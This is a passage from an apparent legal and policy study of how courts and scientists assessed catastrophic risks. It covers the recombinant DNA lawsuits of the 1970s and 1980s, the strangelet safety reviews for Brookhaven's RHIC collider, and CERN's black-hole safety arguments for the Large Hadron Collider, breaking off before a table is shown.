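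The moratorium caused a modest delay, lasting seven months with a last 30-day extension in January. It did not delay Harvard's new laboratories, which would not be ready until May or June, but MIT had some that were ready to start. The city kept the basic arrangement for decades. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the code, still required all users to follow the NIH Guidelines and any "substitutions" for them, so the replacement that NIH drafted in 2026 may bind the city's private companies as well.

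Nationally, companies remained free to ignore the Guidelines. A federal task force recommended legislation to change that, and members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. Supporters of regulation disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local rules such as those in Cambridge, and whether the existing health department or a new commission should be in charge. Scientific societies lobbied against the tougher versions. The bills also seemed less urgent after the Falmouth meeting reached a reassuring conclusion about K-12. By October 1977, one of the scientists who had called for the 1974 moratorium had written that the evidence had changed their assessment of the risk. Many companies were also submitting their work to NIH voluntarily, which made a law seem less necessary.

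### Mack v. Califano: a suit against a safety experiment

In 1978, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Mack v. Califano*, a suit filed in May 1977. The plaintiff was an infant who lived in Frederick, Maryland, near Fort Detrick, where NIH planned to run its polyoma experiment. The experiment would use bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus. The suit alleged that even a minuscule quantity of the new organisms would threaten life and health if it escaped.

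In July the parties agreed to suspend the case until NIH had finished its environmental impact statement on the Guidelines. The statement became final on November 28. It described the P4 laboratory and the weakened bacteria that the researchers would use. The government argued that the plaintiff's experts had misunderstood the experiment, since their affidavits assumed it would use a common strain of *E. coli* that can live in people. The American Society for Microbiology, which the judge allowed to take part, said most scientists now thought that research under the Guidelines would not harm the public.

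In February 1978 Judge Smith refused to stop the experiment. He asked whether NIH had taken a "hard look" at the environmental consequences and decided that it had. He also noted that none of the plaintiff's affidavits established that the experiment was likely to cause harm, and that an injunction would delay important information.

The judge reached a sound result, but one of his reasons went too far. He wrote that following the Guidelines would apparently ensure that no recombinant molecules escaped. NIH had not promised that, and its impact statement discussed how an organism might multiply and spread if it escaped. The better reason was that the experiment combined the strictest physical containment with weakened bacteria, and was meant to produce evidence about the plaintiff's fear that both sides lacked. A permanent injunction would have prevented the experiment from producing it.

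### Diamond v. Chakrabarty: the Supreme Court declines to weigh the danger

Opponents of genetic engineering tried a different argument in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980). Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, had altered a bacterium to break down crude oil, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether he could patent a living organism. The People's Business Commission, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, urged the justices to consider the dangers of genetic engineering. Critics warned that the technology might spread disease and pollution, reduce genetic diversity and lower the value placed on human life.

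The Court allowed the patent by five votes to four and declined to weigh those fears. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that refusing patents might slow the research by reducing its rewards, but would not end it or its risks. He added that the justices were not competent either to dismiss the fears as fantasy or to act on them. Congress could hold hearings, compare the risks with the benefits and pass a law.

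Burger's answer was reasonable in a patent case, since a patent did not depend on whether the invention was safe. But Congress had just failed to pass any law on recombinant DNA, so referring the critics to Congress gave them little immediate help. They could instead sue under NEPA, which a judge could enforce without deciding who was right about the biology.

### Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler: one sentence on dispersal

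The 1976 Guidelines banned the deliberate release of recombinant organisms, but in 1978 NIH allowed its director to make exceptions. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, asked for an exception in 1982. Some bacteria that live on leaves trigger frost. Lindow and Panopoulos had altered such bacteria so that they no longer did this, and wanted to spray them on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. They hoped the altered bacteria would displace the natural ones and protect the crops.

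NIH's advisory committee first voted 7–5 for the plan, with two abstentions. Members asked for more information and raised possible effects on rainfall, because bacteria that form ice on leaves may also help rain form in clouds. The director postponed approval. After the scientists proposed one test site instead of six, the committee voted 19–0 in favor, and the director approved the experiment in June 1983.

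Rifkin's new organization, the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued that September with two environmental groups. The plaintiffs feared that the bacteria would drift away from the plot, establish themselves elsewhere and damage the environment. A congressional subcommittee described releases of this kind as a "low probability, high consequence risk". The trial judge, John Sirica, stopped the experiment in May 1984, about a week before it was due to start. He began his opinion in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1984) by citing *Chakrabarty* and disclaiming any competence to settle the scientific issues.

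The appeal, the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985), depended on what NIH had written down. Judge J. Skelly Wright could find only one sentence on dispersal in the committee's minutes. According to that sentence, insects or wind might move some bacteria, but few live cells would travel and natural processes would limit their survival. A member of the committee had taken it almost word for word from the scientists' proposal.

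NIH had therefore considered whether the bacteria would escape and survive, but not what they might do if they survived. Because the cells can multiply, it is only partly reassuring that few would escape. The university argued that similar bacteria already existed in nature and that chemically produced mutants had caused no problems. Wright answered that the proposal itself described the engineered bacteria as more stable and competitive than the chemical mutants. Those traits might make the bacteria useful to farmers, but they also made experience with other strains a weaker guide to their safety.

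Wright applied the same "hard look" test that Judge Smith had used in *Mack*, and found that NIH had failed it. The agency's own impact statement had named dispersal as a hazard, so NIH could not approve the first deliberate release without seriously examining that hazard, and a bare finding of "no significant risk" was not enough. Courts ordinarily defer to agencies, but NIH had made no reasoned judgment about dispersal to which the court could defer. Wright also noted a warning by Congress's technology office that NIH was both a promoter of genetic research and something close to its regulator.

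The court kept the injunction against the Berkeley experiment until NIH completed an adequate environmental assessment. The injunction also bound the university, because the work could not lawfully proceed without valid NIH approval. But the judges lifted Sirica's broader ban on approving any other release. They required NIH only to consider whether it needed to prepare an impact statement covering the whole series of experiments.

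The plaintiffs had not shown that the bacteria would probably hurt anyone. Under Wright's reading of NEPA they did not have to, because the injury was the government's decision to go ahead without the required study. That injury would be certain and irreparable once the bacteria were in the field, even if they turned out to be safe.

### Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger: the Army's single paragraph

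Later in 1985 the foundation won again, even though the judge rejected its main argument. The Army wanted to build a laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, 87 miles from Salt Lake City, to test protective equipment against airborne germs and toxins. It would have been the fifth U.S. laboratory with the highest level of containment. Two members of a Senate subcommittee had approved the money without a hearing or a formal vote. Rifkin's fellow plaintiffs included a retired admiral and a retired Marine general who lived downwind.

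Opponents of the building argued that the Army would inevitably use it for genetically engineered germs, since the Army had justified the project by citing Soviet work on such weapons and said its existing laboratories were already safe for their current work. The Army replied that it had no plans for recombinant DNA work and would conduct another review if that changed.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985), Judge Joyce Hens Green of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the future use of new agents "purely speculative". She relied on an earlier Supreme Court ruling that the Navy, which had bunkers that could hold nuclear missiles, did not have to write an impact statement on storing missiles there until it proposed to do so. This rule spares agencies from studying every imaginable use of a building, but it also lets them put off the most important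 question until the building exists.

Green then examined the Army's assessment of the work it did admit to planning, which would involve dangerous natural germs and toxins. The assessment described the laboratory in six pages and its environmental effects in one paragraph, which stated that expert review during planning had "precluded" any risk to the environment. It did not discuss the local geography, how uncertain the effects were or what an accident might do. Green found this plainly inadequate and issued a permanent injunction against construction, which the Army could get lifted by writing an adequate assessment.

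She also gave weight to the size of the possible harm, writing that an accident was improbable but could have extraordinary and perhaps irreparable consequences. This is close to reasoning from expected loss, though she attached no numbers to it. She had already found that the Army had broken the law, and she used this reasoning only to decide whether to stop the work.

Green was less convincing when she held that the safe operation of similar laboratories elsewhere had "no bearing" on the assessment. Their record is some evidence of how often germs escape, though not of what would happen if they escaped at Dugway. She let the Army decide which hazards to analyze and whether to include the "worst case" study that the plaintiffs wanted. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that NEPA does not require one.

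### Whether the delay bought any safety

Judge George MacKinnon, a member of the *Heckler* panel, wrote the best-known criticism of these rulings. He agreed with the outcome but thought that knowledgeable scientists had good reason to approve the Berkeley experiment, because similar organisms already lived in the area. He thought the extra paperwork would mostly calm a public that new science easily frightened. He also pointed out that the foundation had ignored NIH's invitation to comment and raised its objections only in court. He wrote that it would be a "national catastrophe" if lawsuits of this kind crippled genetic engineering.

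Part of this criticism is hard to answer, because NEPA governs only procedure and NIH could write a better assessment and then approve the same experiment. Delay can even reduce safety. The suit in *Mack* challenged an experiment meant to test safety and lasted almost nine months, though NIH spent much of that time finishing its impact statement.

Green replied that the agency controls how long the delay lasts, since an agency in a hurry can write a good environmental assessment quickly. Review can also change a project before anything irreversible happens. Doubts from NIH's own committee had already led the Berkeley scientists to cut their test from six sites to one. The court could not promise a similar improvement, but it could preserve the chance of one.

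Later events gave some support to both sides. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), another judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to block a nearly identical field test by a private company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, which had a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency, so opponents could not use the courts to stop such work indefinitely. But the Berkeley test did not take place until 1987, three years late, after further reviews and local opposition. Neither test caused the feared ecological damage. MacKinnon's guess about the bacteria was right, although this does not prove that NIH had looked carefully enough in 1983.

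Green had presumed that an agency's violation of NEPA warranted an injunction. In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a case about genetically engineered alfalfa, the Supreme Court rejected that presumption and required plaintiffs to satisfy the ordinary test for an injunction. A plaintiff who proves that an agency never studied a danger may still win the case, but can no longer count on the court to halt the work.

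## The Brookhaven collider and the strangelet question, 1999 to 2000

In 1999 the US Department of Energy faced a claim that one of its own machines, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, could cause a catastrophe. The collider strips the electrons from heavy atoms, usually gold, and drives the bare nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring at 99.995 percent of the speed of light. Where the beams cross, some nuclei collide head-on at about 4 trillion degrees Celsius, hot enough to break protons and neutrons into the quarks inside them and the gluons that hold the quarks together. According to Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000), physicists think matter was in this state in the first microseconds of the universe.

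After Scientific American described the project in March 1999, some readers wrote to the magazine in alarm. One of them, Walter Wagner, asked whether RHIC would certainly stay below the energy needed to make a small black hole. The magazine printed his letter in July with a reply from Frank Wilczek, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who later won a Nobel Prize. Wilczek dismissed the possibility of a black hole but mentioned "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks. He compared the feared disaster to ice-9, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches, but said it was not plausible.

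Scientific American later reported that the exchange had prompted a wave of newspaper stories. That July, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, convened a committee of physicists to review three scenarios: a black hole, a strangelet, and a collapse of empty space into a more stable state (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC*, 1999).

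### An earlier scare at Berkeley

A similar fear had arisen in the 1970s at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. Kapusta (2008), who was a graduate student there, describes it in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*. The theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick had suggested that very dense nuclear matter might be stable. The laboratory's new accelerator, the Bevalac, was meant to compress nuclei to several times their normal density. At a conference in 1974, someone asked what would happen if such matter could also grow.

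Experiments with light nuclei went ahead. In January 1978, before an upgrade that would allow much heavier nuclei, a committee of seven physicists met in private for a day and a half. Its members included Lee and the head of the laboratory's nuclear science division. They agreed unanimously that there was no danger, partly because cosmic rays had struck the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without converting it. Their one-page position paper never circulated widely. When Kapusta later asked for a copy, the director's office could not find one, and he got it from a colleague. Brookhaven, by contrast, put its report on the web, where outsiders found mistakes in it.

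### The conditions for a strangelet disaster

Ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks. Strange quarks are heavier and normally decay within a fraction of a second. The exclusion principle of quantum physics prevents two identical quarks from occupying the same state, so packing many together forces some into high-energy states. Adding strange quarks makes more low-energy states available, and in dense matter the reduction in energy might outweigh their extra mass. The physicist Edward Witten proposed in 1984 that strange matter, which contains all three kinds of quark, might therefore be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Nuclei would still not turn into it by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change into strange quarks at once.

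Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the published version of the Brookhaven committee's report, identified four conditions for a dangerous strangelet. A disaster would also require the strangelet to survive and grow, which makes five:

1. Strange matter is stable in bulk without the enormous pressure found inside a neutron star.
2. Lumps small enough for a collider to make last at least long enough to come to rest, about a ten-millionth of a second.
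3. The stable form has a negative electric charge.
4. RHIC's collisions can produce such a lump.
5. The lump survives being slowed down by the surrounding material, and then keeps growing.

A strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, gather electrons and sit in the wall of the collider like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, which would make the strangelet positive. It could then capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculated that a strangelet weighing about 0.3 billionths of a gram would sink to the center of the Earth. If it consumed the whole planet, it would leave a ball about 100 meters in radius.

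Jaffe and colleagues thought of several ways the growth might stop. For instance, the strangelet might reach a stable size with a positive charge, or the energy released might break it apart. They did not know how to calculate any of these, so they did not count them as evidence of safety. They accepted that a stable, negatively charged strangelet might be dangerous if RHIC could make one.

### The case from theory

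The committee considered each of the first four conditions unlikely. Nobody had found stable strange matter. Small lumps should be less stable than large ones because a larger share of their material is at the surface. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them, which would make its charge positive.

The committee put most weight on how hard a strangelet would be to make. Strangelets are cold and dense, whereas the collisions are extremely hot, so producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. The committee estimated the odds with a model based on data from an older Brookhaven accelerator. In this model, each extra proton or neutron that joins a clump multiplies the probability by 0.02, and each unit of strangeness multiplies it by another 0.2. A typical dangerous strangelet would have the mass of 20 protons and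 contain 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a clump of two particles, which leaves 18 to add:

0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision.

RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, so the chance of making even one such strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The committee considered this estimate generous because it assumed that any suitable clump would turn into strange matter. Most models also predicted fewer strangelets at higher energies, which would make RHIC safer than accelerators that had already run. Searches at those accelerators had found no strangelets, although they could not have detected any produced less often than about once in a billion collisions.

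A risk estimate as small as 10⁻³⁵ holds only if the model behind it is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is much larger than that. Jaffe and colleagues answered that several independent theoretical arguments would have to fail together. Dar and colleagues thought strangelet production at RHIC very hard to imagine, but did not believe existing theory could settle the question, so they looked for a limit on the risk based on what had already happened in nature.

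### The Moon and the cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. Their collisions have long occurred in nature without disaster, which limits how dangerous the same collisions in a collider can be. This argument works very well against the fear that empty space could collapse. A collapse would spread at the speed of light, and about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions of iron nuclei have taken place close enough, and long enough ago, for the effects to have reached us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives an upper limit on the risk of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The limit for nuclei as heavy as gold, which are rarer in cosmic rays, is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

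To assess the risk from strangelets, the committee looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays and has plenty of iron in its soil. About 2 × 10²² collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy have occurred on its surface in five billion years. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the products fly forward at great speed and a strangelet would probably break up when it hit other nuclei. At RHIC the two beams have equal and opposite momentum, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest.

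Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a lunar strangelet was a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC. That leaves the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁶ collisions. If more than one in 2 × 10¹⁶ had produced a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would probably have been converted by now. Multiplying that limit by RHIC's planned collisions gives

(1 ÷ 2 × 10¹⁶) × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10⁻⁵,

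or at most one chance in 100,000 over ten years. Other assumptions gave very different answers. Collisions at lower energies are far more common on the Moon, and the committee thought them more likely to make strangelets. Counting those reduced the limit to one in 50 billion. Counting only cosmic rays as heavy as gold, at RHIC's energy, gave no limit at all.

### The argument from supernovae

Dar and colleagues had pointed out that strangelets made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon might be moving too fast to survive. This would be the case if strangelets formed only at rest relative to the collision as a whole, and the Moon's existence would then not be evidence that RHIC was safe. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. These collisions are rare, but space is very large and they have been happening for billions of years.

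A strangelet made this way would drift until it became part of a new star. It would then convert the star to strange matter, releasing enough energy to look like a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae per thousand years, and the physicists assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. They calculated that fewer than one in 10¹⁹ RHIC collisions could produce a dangerous strangelet. They counted only collisions between very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy or above, and only strangelets moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light.

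RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the annual risk was at most one in 500 million. If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to resemble supernovae, the extra light from all the affected stars would give a similar limit. In the most pessimistic case, where consuming a star took far longer still, the limit would be 100 times weaker.

"Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?" (1999) concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". This was wrong, because if the annual risk were one in 500 million, the chance of a disaster at some point in that period would be about 63 percent. The paper had shown only that a disaster early in the period was unlikely.

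### How the limits could fail

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, examined the two arguments as a devil's advocate. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he noted that even the most reassuring data could yield a limit only with theoretical assumptions. Someone who claims that a risk is below one in 50 million has to be about that sure of every assumption behind the claim. Neither safety paper included an argument that its assumptions were that certain.

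The Moon argument mostly uses iron as a substitute for gold, although a gold nucleus is more than three times as heavy. If only collisions between two gold nuclei make dangerous strangelets, the Moon's survival sets no limit on the risk, however fast the products move. The supernova argument avoids this problem but assumes that strangelets last long enough to get into a star. Kent pointed out that a strangelet with a lifetime between a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth if RHIC made it, whereas almost all of those made in space would decay harmlessly. He thought the weakest assumption was that a slow strangelet would hold together in collisions about as well as an ordinary nucleus.

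To escape both limits, a strangelet would need at least two special properties, such as forming only from gold and having a limited lifetime. Jaffe and colleagues considered such combinations contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. They also pointed out that a gap in the cosmic-ray argument does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely to exist. Kent agreed that his objections did not affect the theoretical case, but he had shown that the cosmic-ray evidence could not provide a fully independent check on it.

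Kent and Wagner also suggested that a positively charged strangelet could be dangerous. Wagner suggested that one might grow by fusing with light atoms. The committee calculated the rate for an example at room temperature and got about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ per second, which is effectively zero. Kent was concerned about the Sun, where the pressure could overcome the electrical repulsion. He thought the danger small because somebody would have to send contaminated laboratory equipment there, but he warned that such material would need careful handling.

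### From a published limit to expected deaths

In a second paper, Kent put the loopholes aside and asked whether the limits would be reassuring even if they were correct. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied each limit by the six billion people then alive. For the supernova limit over ten years,

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

The table applies the same calculation to the limits in the revised Brookhaven paper.

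| Evidence and assumption | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supernovae, iron collisions at lower energies | 1 in 10²¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Moon, iron collisions at lower energies | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, gold striking iron at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron collisions at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
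| Moon, gold striking iron at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |

These figures show the worst outcome that each piece of evidence fails to rule out. They are not predictions, and Kent emphasized that the real risk could be zero. His test was whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the limit allowed. He thought it clear that the government would never have approved RHIC if the experiment had been certain to kill 120 members of the public.

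Álvaro de Rújula, who co-wrote the supernova paper, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent was responding to people who had described the limit as sufficient reassurance on its own, and the size of the loss is relevant to that claim. De Rújula would have been right if Kent had been forecasting deaths.

Kent also compared the limits with existing safety policy. British guidelines on nuclear waste called for reducing risk until it fell below one in a million per year, for events that would typically kill a few people. Applying the same standard to everyone alive would require a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting the people who might live in the next billion years would lower this to 10⁻²².

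People involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had discussed a much looser standard. Under this "asteroid test", a man-made risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not normally give anyone the right to impose an avoidable one. For example, the fact that everyone dies eventually would not justify an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

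Only one of the cosmic-ray limits for strangelets is below 10⁻¹⁵. Jaffe and colleagues reworked the supernova argument to count iron nuclei at lower energies and got a limit of about 10⁻²¹ over ten years. That limit holds only if iron produces strangelets about as readily as gold does, and if the strangelets last long enough to enter a star. The committee's theoretical estimate of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ easily meets even the stricter standard. Both figures rely on theory, so whether RHIC was acceptably safe depended mostly on how far people trusted that theory. Kent deliberately left that question open.

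### How the Brookhaven paper changed

The committee's original report, dated September 28, 1999, gave lunar limits ten times weaker than the later ones. One of them allowed a risk of about one in 10,000 that RHIC would destroy the Earth, and the committee wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". It also described the supernova limit as 100 million times lower than safety required. By that standard, RHIC could have been called safe even if it was likely to destroy the Earth within about five years.

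Kent told the authors that these statements could not be right, and he later guessed at how the mistake had happened. The committee had shown that a strangelet disaster was not probable, because if it were, the Moon would almost certainly be gone. But this argument does not rule out a small probability. A risk of one in 10,000 at RHIC would still have left the Moon with about a 37 percent chance of surviving to the present.

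In the revised version of May 2000, Jaffe and colleagues tightened the calculations, dropped the word "comfortable" and stated that they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They also acknowledged the problem of short-lived strangelets and thanked Kent and Wagner for corresponding with them about it. Wagner was then suing to stop the collider. Jaffe and colleagues still considered RHIC safe, but now based that view explicitly on theory and treated the cosmic-ray limits as secondary.

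This was a proper scientific correction, but Brookhaven did little to publicize it. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original report. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiments partly because of that report, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. His own published article mistakenly gave the weakest limit as one in 5,000. He corrected it to one in 10,000 in 2015 after Johnson, the law professor, asked about it.

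### Who chose the reviewers

Marburger chose all four members of the committee: Wilczek, Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. Jaffe told MIT's student newspaper that Marburger had been in a difficult position, because ignoring an "absurd" safety question would have damaged the laboratory's reputation, but appointing a panel made the question look legitimate. Two Harvard physicists, Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, disagreed that the question was absurd and called it "a fair concern", although they thought the two safety papers had answered it.

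Judge Richard Posner objected that every committee member either planned to take part in RHIC or wanted its results for his own theories. Kapusta defended the committee by saying that, as far as he knew, the two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and the two theorists had never written a paper together. He added that physicists enjoy finding fault with one another's work. This answers a charge of personal loyalty well, but all four could still have an interest in seeing the machine run. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who considered the risk tiny, suggested that Brookhaven appoint two teams, one to assess the danger objectively and one to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous.

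Some of the expert criticism was unplanned. The supernova paper identified the weakness in the Moon argument, and the Brookhaven committee's revision described a weakness in the supernova argument. All three of the paper's authors wrote it at CERN, where two of them worked and which was planning similar collisions. Johnson remarked that their defense of RHIC was not necessarily selfless. CERN did, however, give Kent financial support for his critique of acceptable risk. Other physicists considered the expert critics' arguments, but neither laboratory gave the critics a formal part in the decision.

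### Posner's cost-benefit argument

Posner calculated a net loss of $100 million for RHIC, the Long Island collider. He assumed a risk of one in ten million per year, 50 times the supernova limit of one in 500 million. Using that limit and leaving everything else unchanged cuts the expected loss over ten years from $500 million to $10 million, and the project shows a net gain of $390 million. The supernova paper's most pessimistic limit, one in five million per year, would raise the expected loss to $1 billion. But that limit applies to a very slow catastrophe, and discounting a loss so far in the future would reduce it to almost nothing in Posner's calculation.

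Posner also made a more general argument that did not depend on a precise probability. He thought the experiments mainly satisfied physicists' curiosity and saw little sign that they helped anyone else. If the public gained nothing, he reasoned, even a slight risk of global catastrophe was a compelling reason to stop paying for them. This argument gives little value to basic knowledge, whose uses are hard to predict. Even Kent, who was no defender of the laboratories, accepted that research like RHIC's might lead to discoveries that would save many lives.

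Posner also wanted Congress to consider creating a federal board that would review projects in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. The board would have taken the decision away from the laboratory, but it would still have needed a standard for deciding which risks were undue.

### The lawsuits

Wagner sued in federal court in San Francisco in May 1999, two months before the magazine printed his letter, and in New York in March 2000. He had apparently tried to stop another accelerator, the Bevalac, in the 1980s, according to *Disaster caused by Heavy Ion Collisions at RHIC?*, a paper on the affair.

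The court dismissed the New York case on May 26, 2000. In California, Wagner's side submitted an affidavit from H. Kimball Hansen, a retired astronomy professor at Brigham Young University, who called the supernova argument "wholly faulty", but that suit did not stop the collider either. Neither case led to a meaningful review of whether the risk was acceptable, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*. The courts therefore never decided whether a safety report by physicists with an interest in the experiment would count as the "hard look" that judges had demanded of NIH and the Army.

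### What RHIC's operating record shows

RHIC began running in 2000. The original plan was to collide gold for ten years, but the collider was still running in 2015. By then Brookhaven had also used copper and uranium, and upgrades were producing many times more collisions than the original design allowed. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* reports that the laboratory had not commissioned a new safety assessment. In 2014 Brookhaven's press office passed on its physicists' view that the program was safe because the collisions so far had caused "no issue".

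The record is good evidence against a fast disaster that was likely in any given year, but much weaker evidence against a rare one, since a program with a one-in-10,000 risk would almost always run for years without incident. It is weaker still against a slow disaster. Dar and colleagues did not try to estimate how long a strangelet would take to grow large enough to sink to the center of the Earth, and they considered cases in which the planet would last for billions of years.

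The extra collisions also affect the published limits, which apply to 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions. Ten times as many collisions would make each limit ten times weaker, so the supernova limit would rise from one in 50 million to one in five million. The committee's theoretical estimate of the risk would rise only from 2 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2 × 10⁻³⁴.

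## The safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) fills a 27-kilometer tunnel near Geneva. Its designers meant it to collide protons at 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), about seven times the energy of any earlier machine. Some people still worried about strangelets, but most public alarm before its planned start in 2008 was about microscopic black holes. CERN published safety reviews in 2003 and 2008. In the second, physicists tried to show that the collider would be safe even if a central prediction about black holes was wrong.

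### Extra dimensions and black holes

Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make a black hole because its proton collisions release too little energy. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the energy of one collision to that of two mosquitoes colliding. Making a black hole would take hundreds of trillions of times more.

Physicists had speculated since the 1920s that space might have extra dimensions too small to notice, and in 1998 some proposed that such dimensions could explain why gravity is so weak. If gravity spreads into them and other forces do not, gravity will seem weak over ordinary distances but be much stronger over very short ones. In ordinary three-dimensional space, halving the distance between two particles makes their gravitational attraction four times as strong. With two extra dimensions, halving a very short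 distance would make it 16 times as strong. Gravity might then be strong enough for the LHC to make black holes, each with the mass of at most about 15,000 protons. Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg calculated in 2001 that the collider might produce up to one per second.

### Why evaporation was not enough

Physicists expected these black holes to disappear within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking had argued in the 1970s that black holes emit radiation and lose mass, and the smallest should do so fastest. CERN's first panel, the LHC Safety Study Group, relied on this argument in 2003 when it concluded that black holes posed no conceivable risk.

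Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and Dimopoulos and Landsberg had suggested using colliders to test for it. Critics asked why CERN's safety case assumed an effect that its own experiments might test. Hawking's derivation also involved waves of such high frequency that the known laws of physics may not apply to them. The physicist William Unruh called the derivation nonsense, though he thought the effect was "almost certainly right" because comparable systems show a similar effect.

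Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave a more general reason to expect the black holes to decay. In quantum theory, an object made from quarks can break up into ordinary particles again unless a conserved property prevents it, and these black holes would have no such property. Giddings and Mangano considered this argument very strong, but also worked out what would happen if it was wrong. CERN's second review took its black-hole calculations from their paper.

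### Why the Earth's survival does not settle the question

Ellis and colleagues started with the cosmic-ray argument. Because a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, it needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a head-on collision between two LHC protons. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that energy have hit the Earth, while about 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs had already occurred naturally on Earth.

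Those numbers are less reassuring about black holes than they seem, because a black hole made at the LHC might emerge slowly, like a strangelet at RHIC, whereas one made by a cosmic ray would keep moving at almost the speed of light.

A black hole's electric charge would determine whether it stopped. Most would be charged at first, because the colliding quarks are charged, and electric forces would slow them down. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV and that the Sun would stop heavier ones. Since the Earth and the Sun are still here, charged black holes are not a danger. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity and would have to pass through about 3 million kilometers of rock to slow down, more than 200 times the width of the Earth. Most neutral black holes from the LHC would fly into space, but a few might be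 slow enough to stay.

Only a black hole that was both stable and neutral could therefore be dangerous. Giddings and Mangano thought this combination very unlikely, because the process that should remove the charge relies on much the same quantum physics as Hawking radiation, and nobody had a consistent theory in which black holes lost their charge but did not evaporate. The two physicists could not strictly rule it out, so they calculated how fast such a black hole would grow.

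### White dwarfs and neutron stars

At first the black hole would absorb single atomic nuclei, whenever its gravity overcame the electric forces holding a nucleus in place. Once its reach exceeded the size of an atom, the surrounding matter would flow in like a fluid. The rate of growth depends mainly on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometers, the Sun would reach the end of its life before the black hole did noticeable damage, but if it is greater, the black hole might destroy the Earth before then.

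Giddings and Mangano studied white dwarfs and neutron stars to rule out the dangerous cases. A white dwarf packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is denser still. The characteristic distance over which a black hole would slow down is 3 million kilometers in the Earth, about 1.5 kilometers in a white dwarf and less than a tenth of a millimeter in a neutron star, so these stars would have trapped black holes made by cosmic rays. Under comparable conditions, a black hole would also grow about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth.

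The table gives their time scales. They assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

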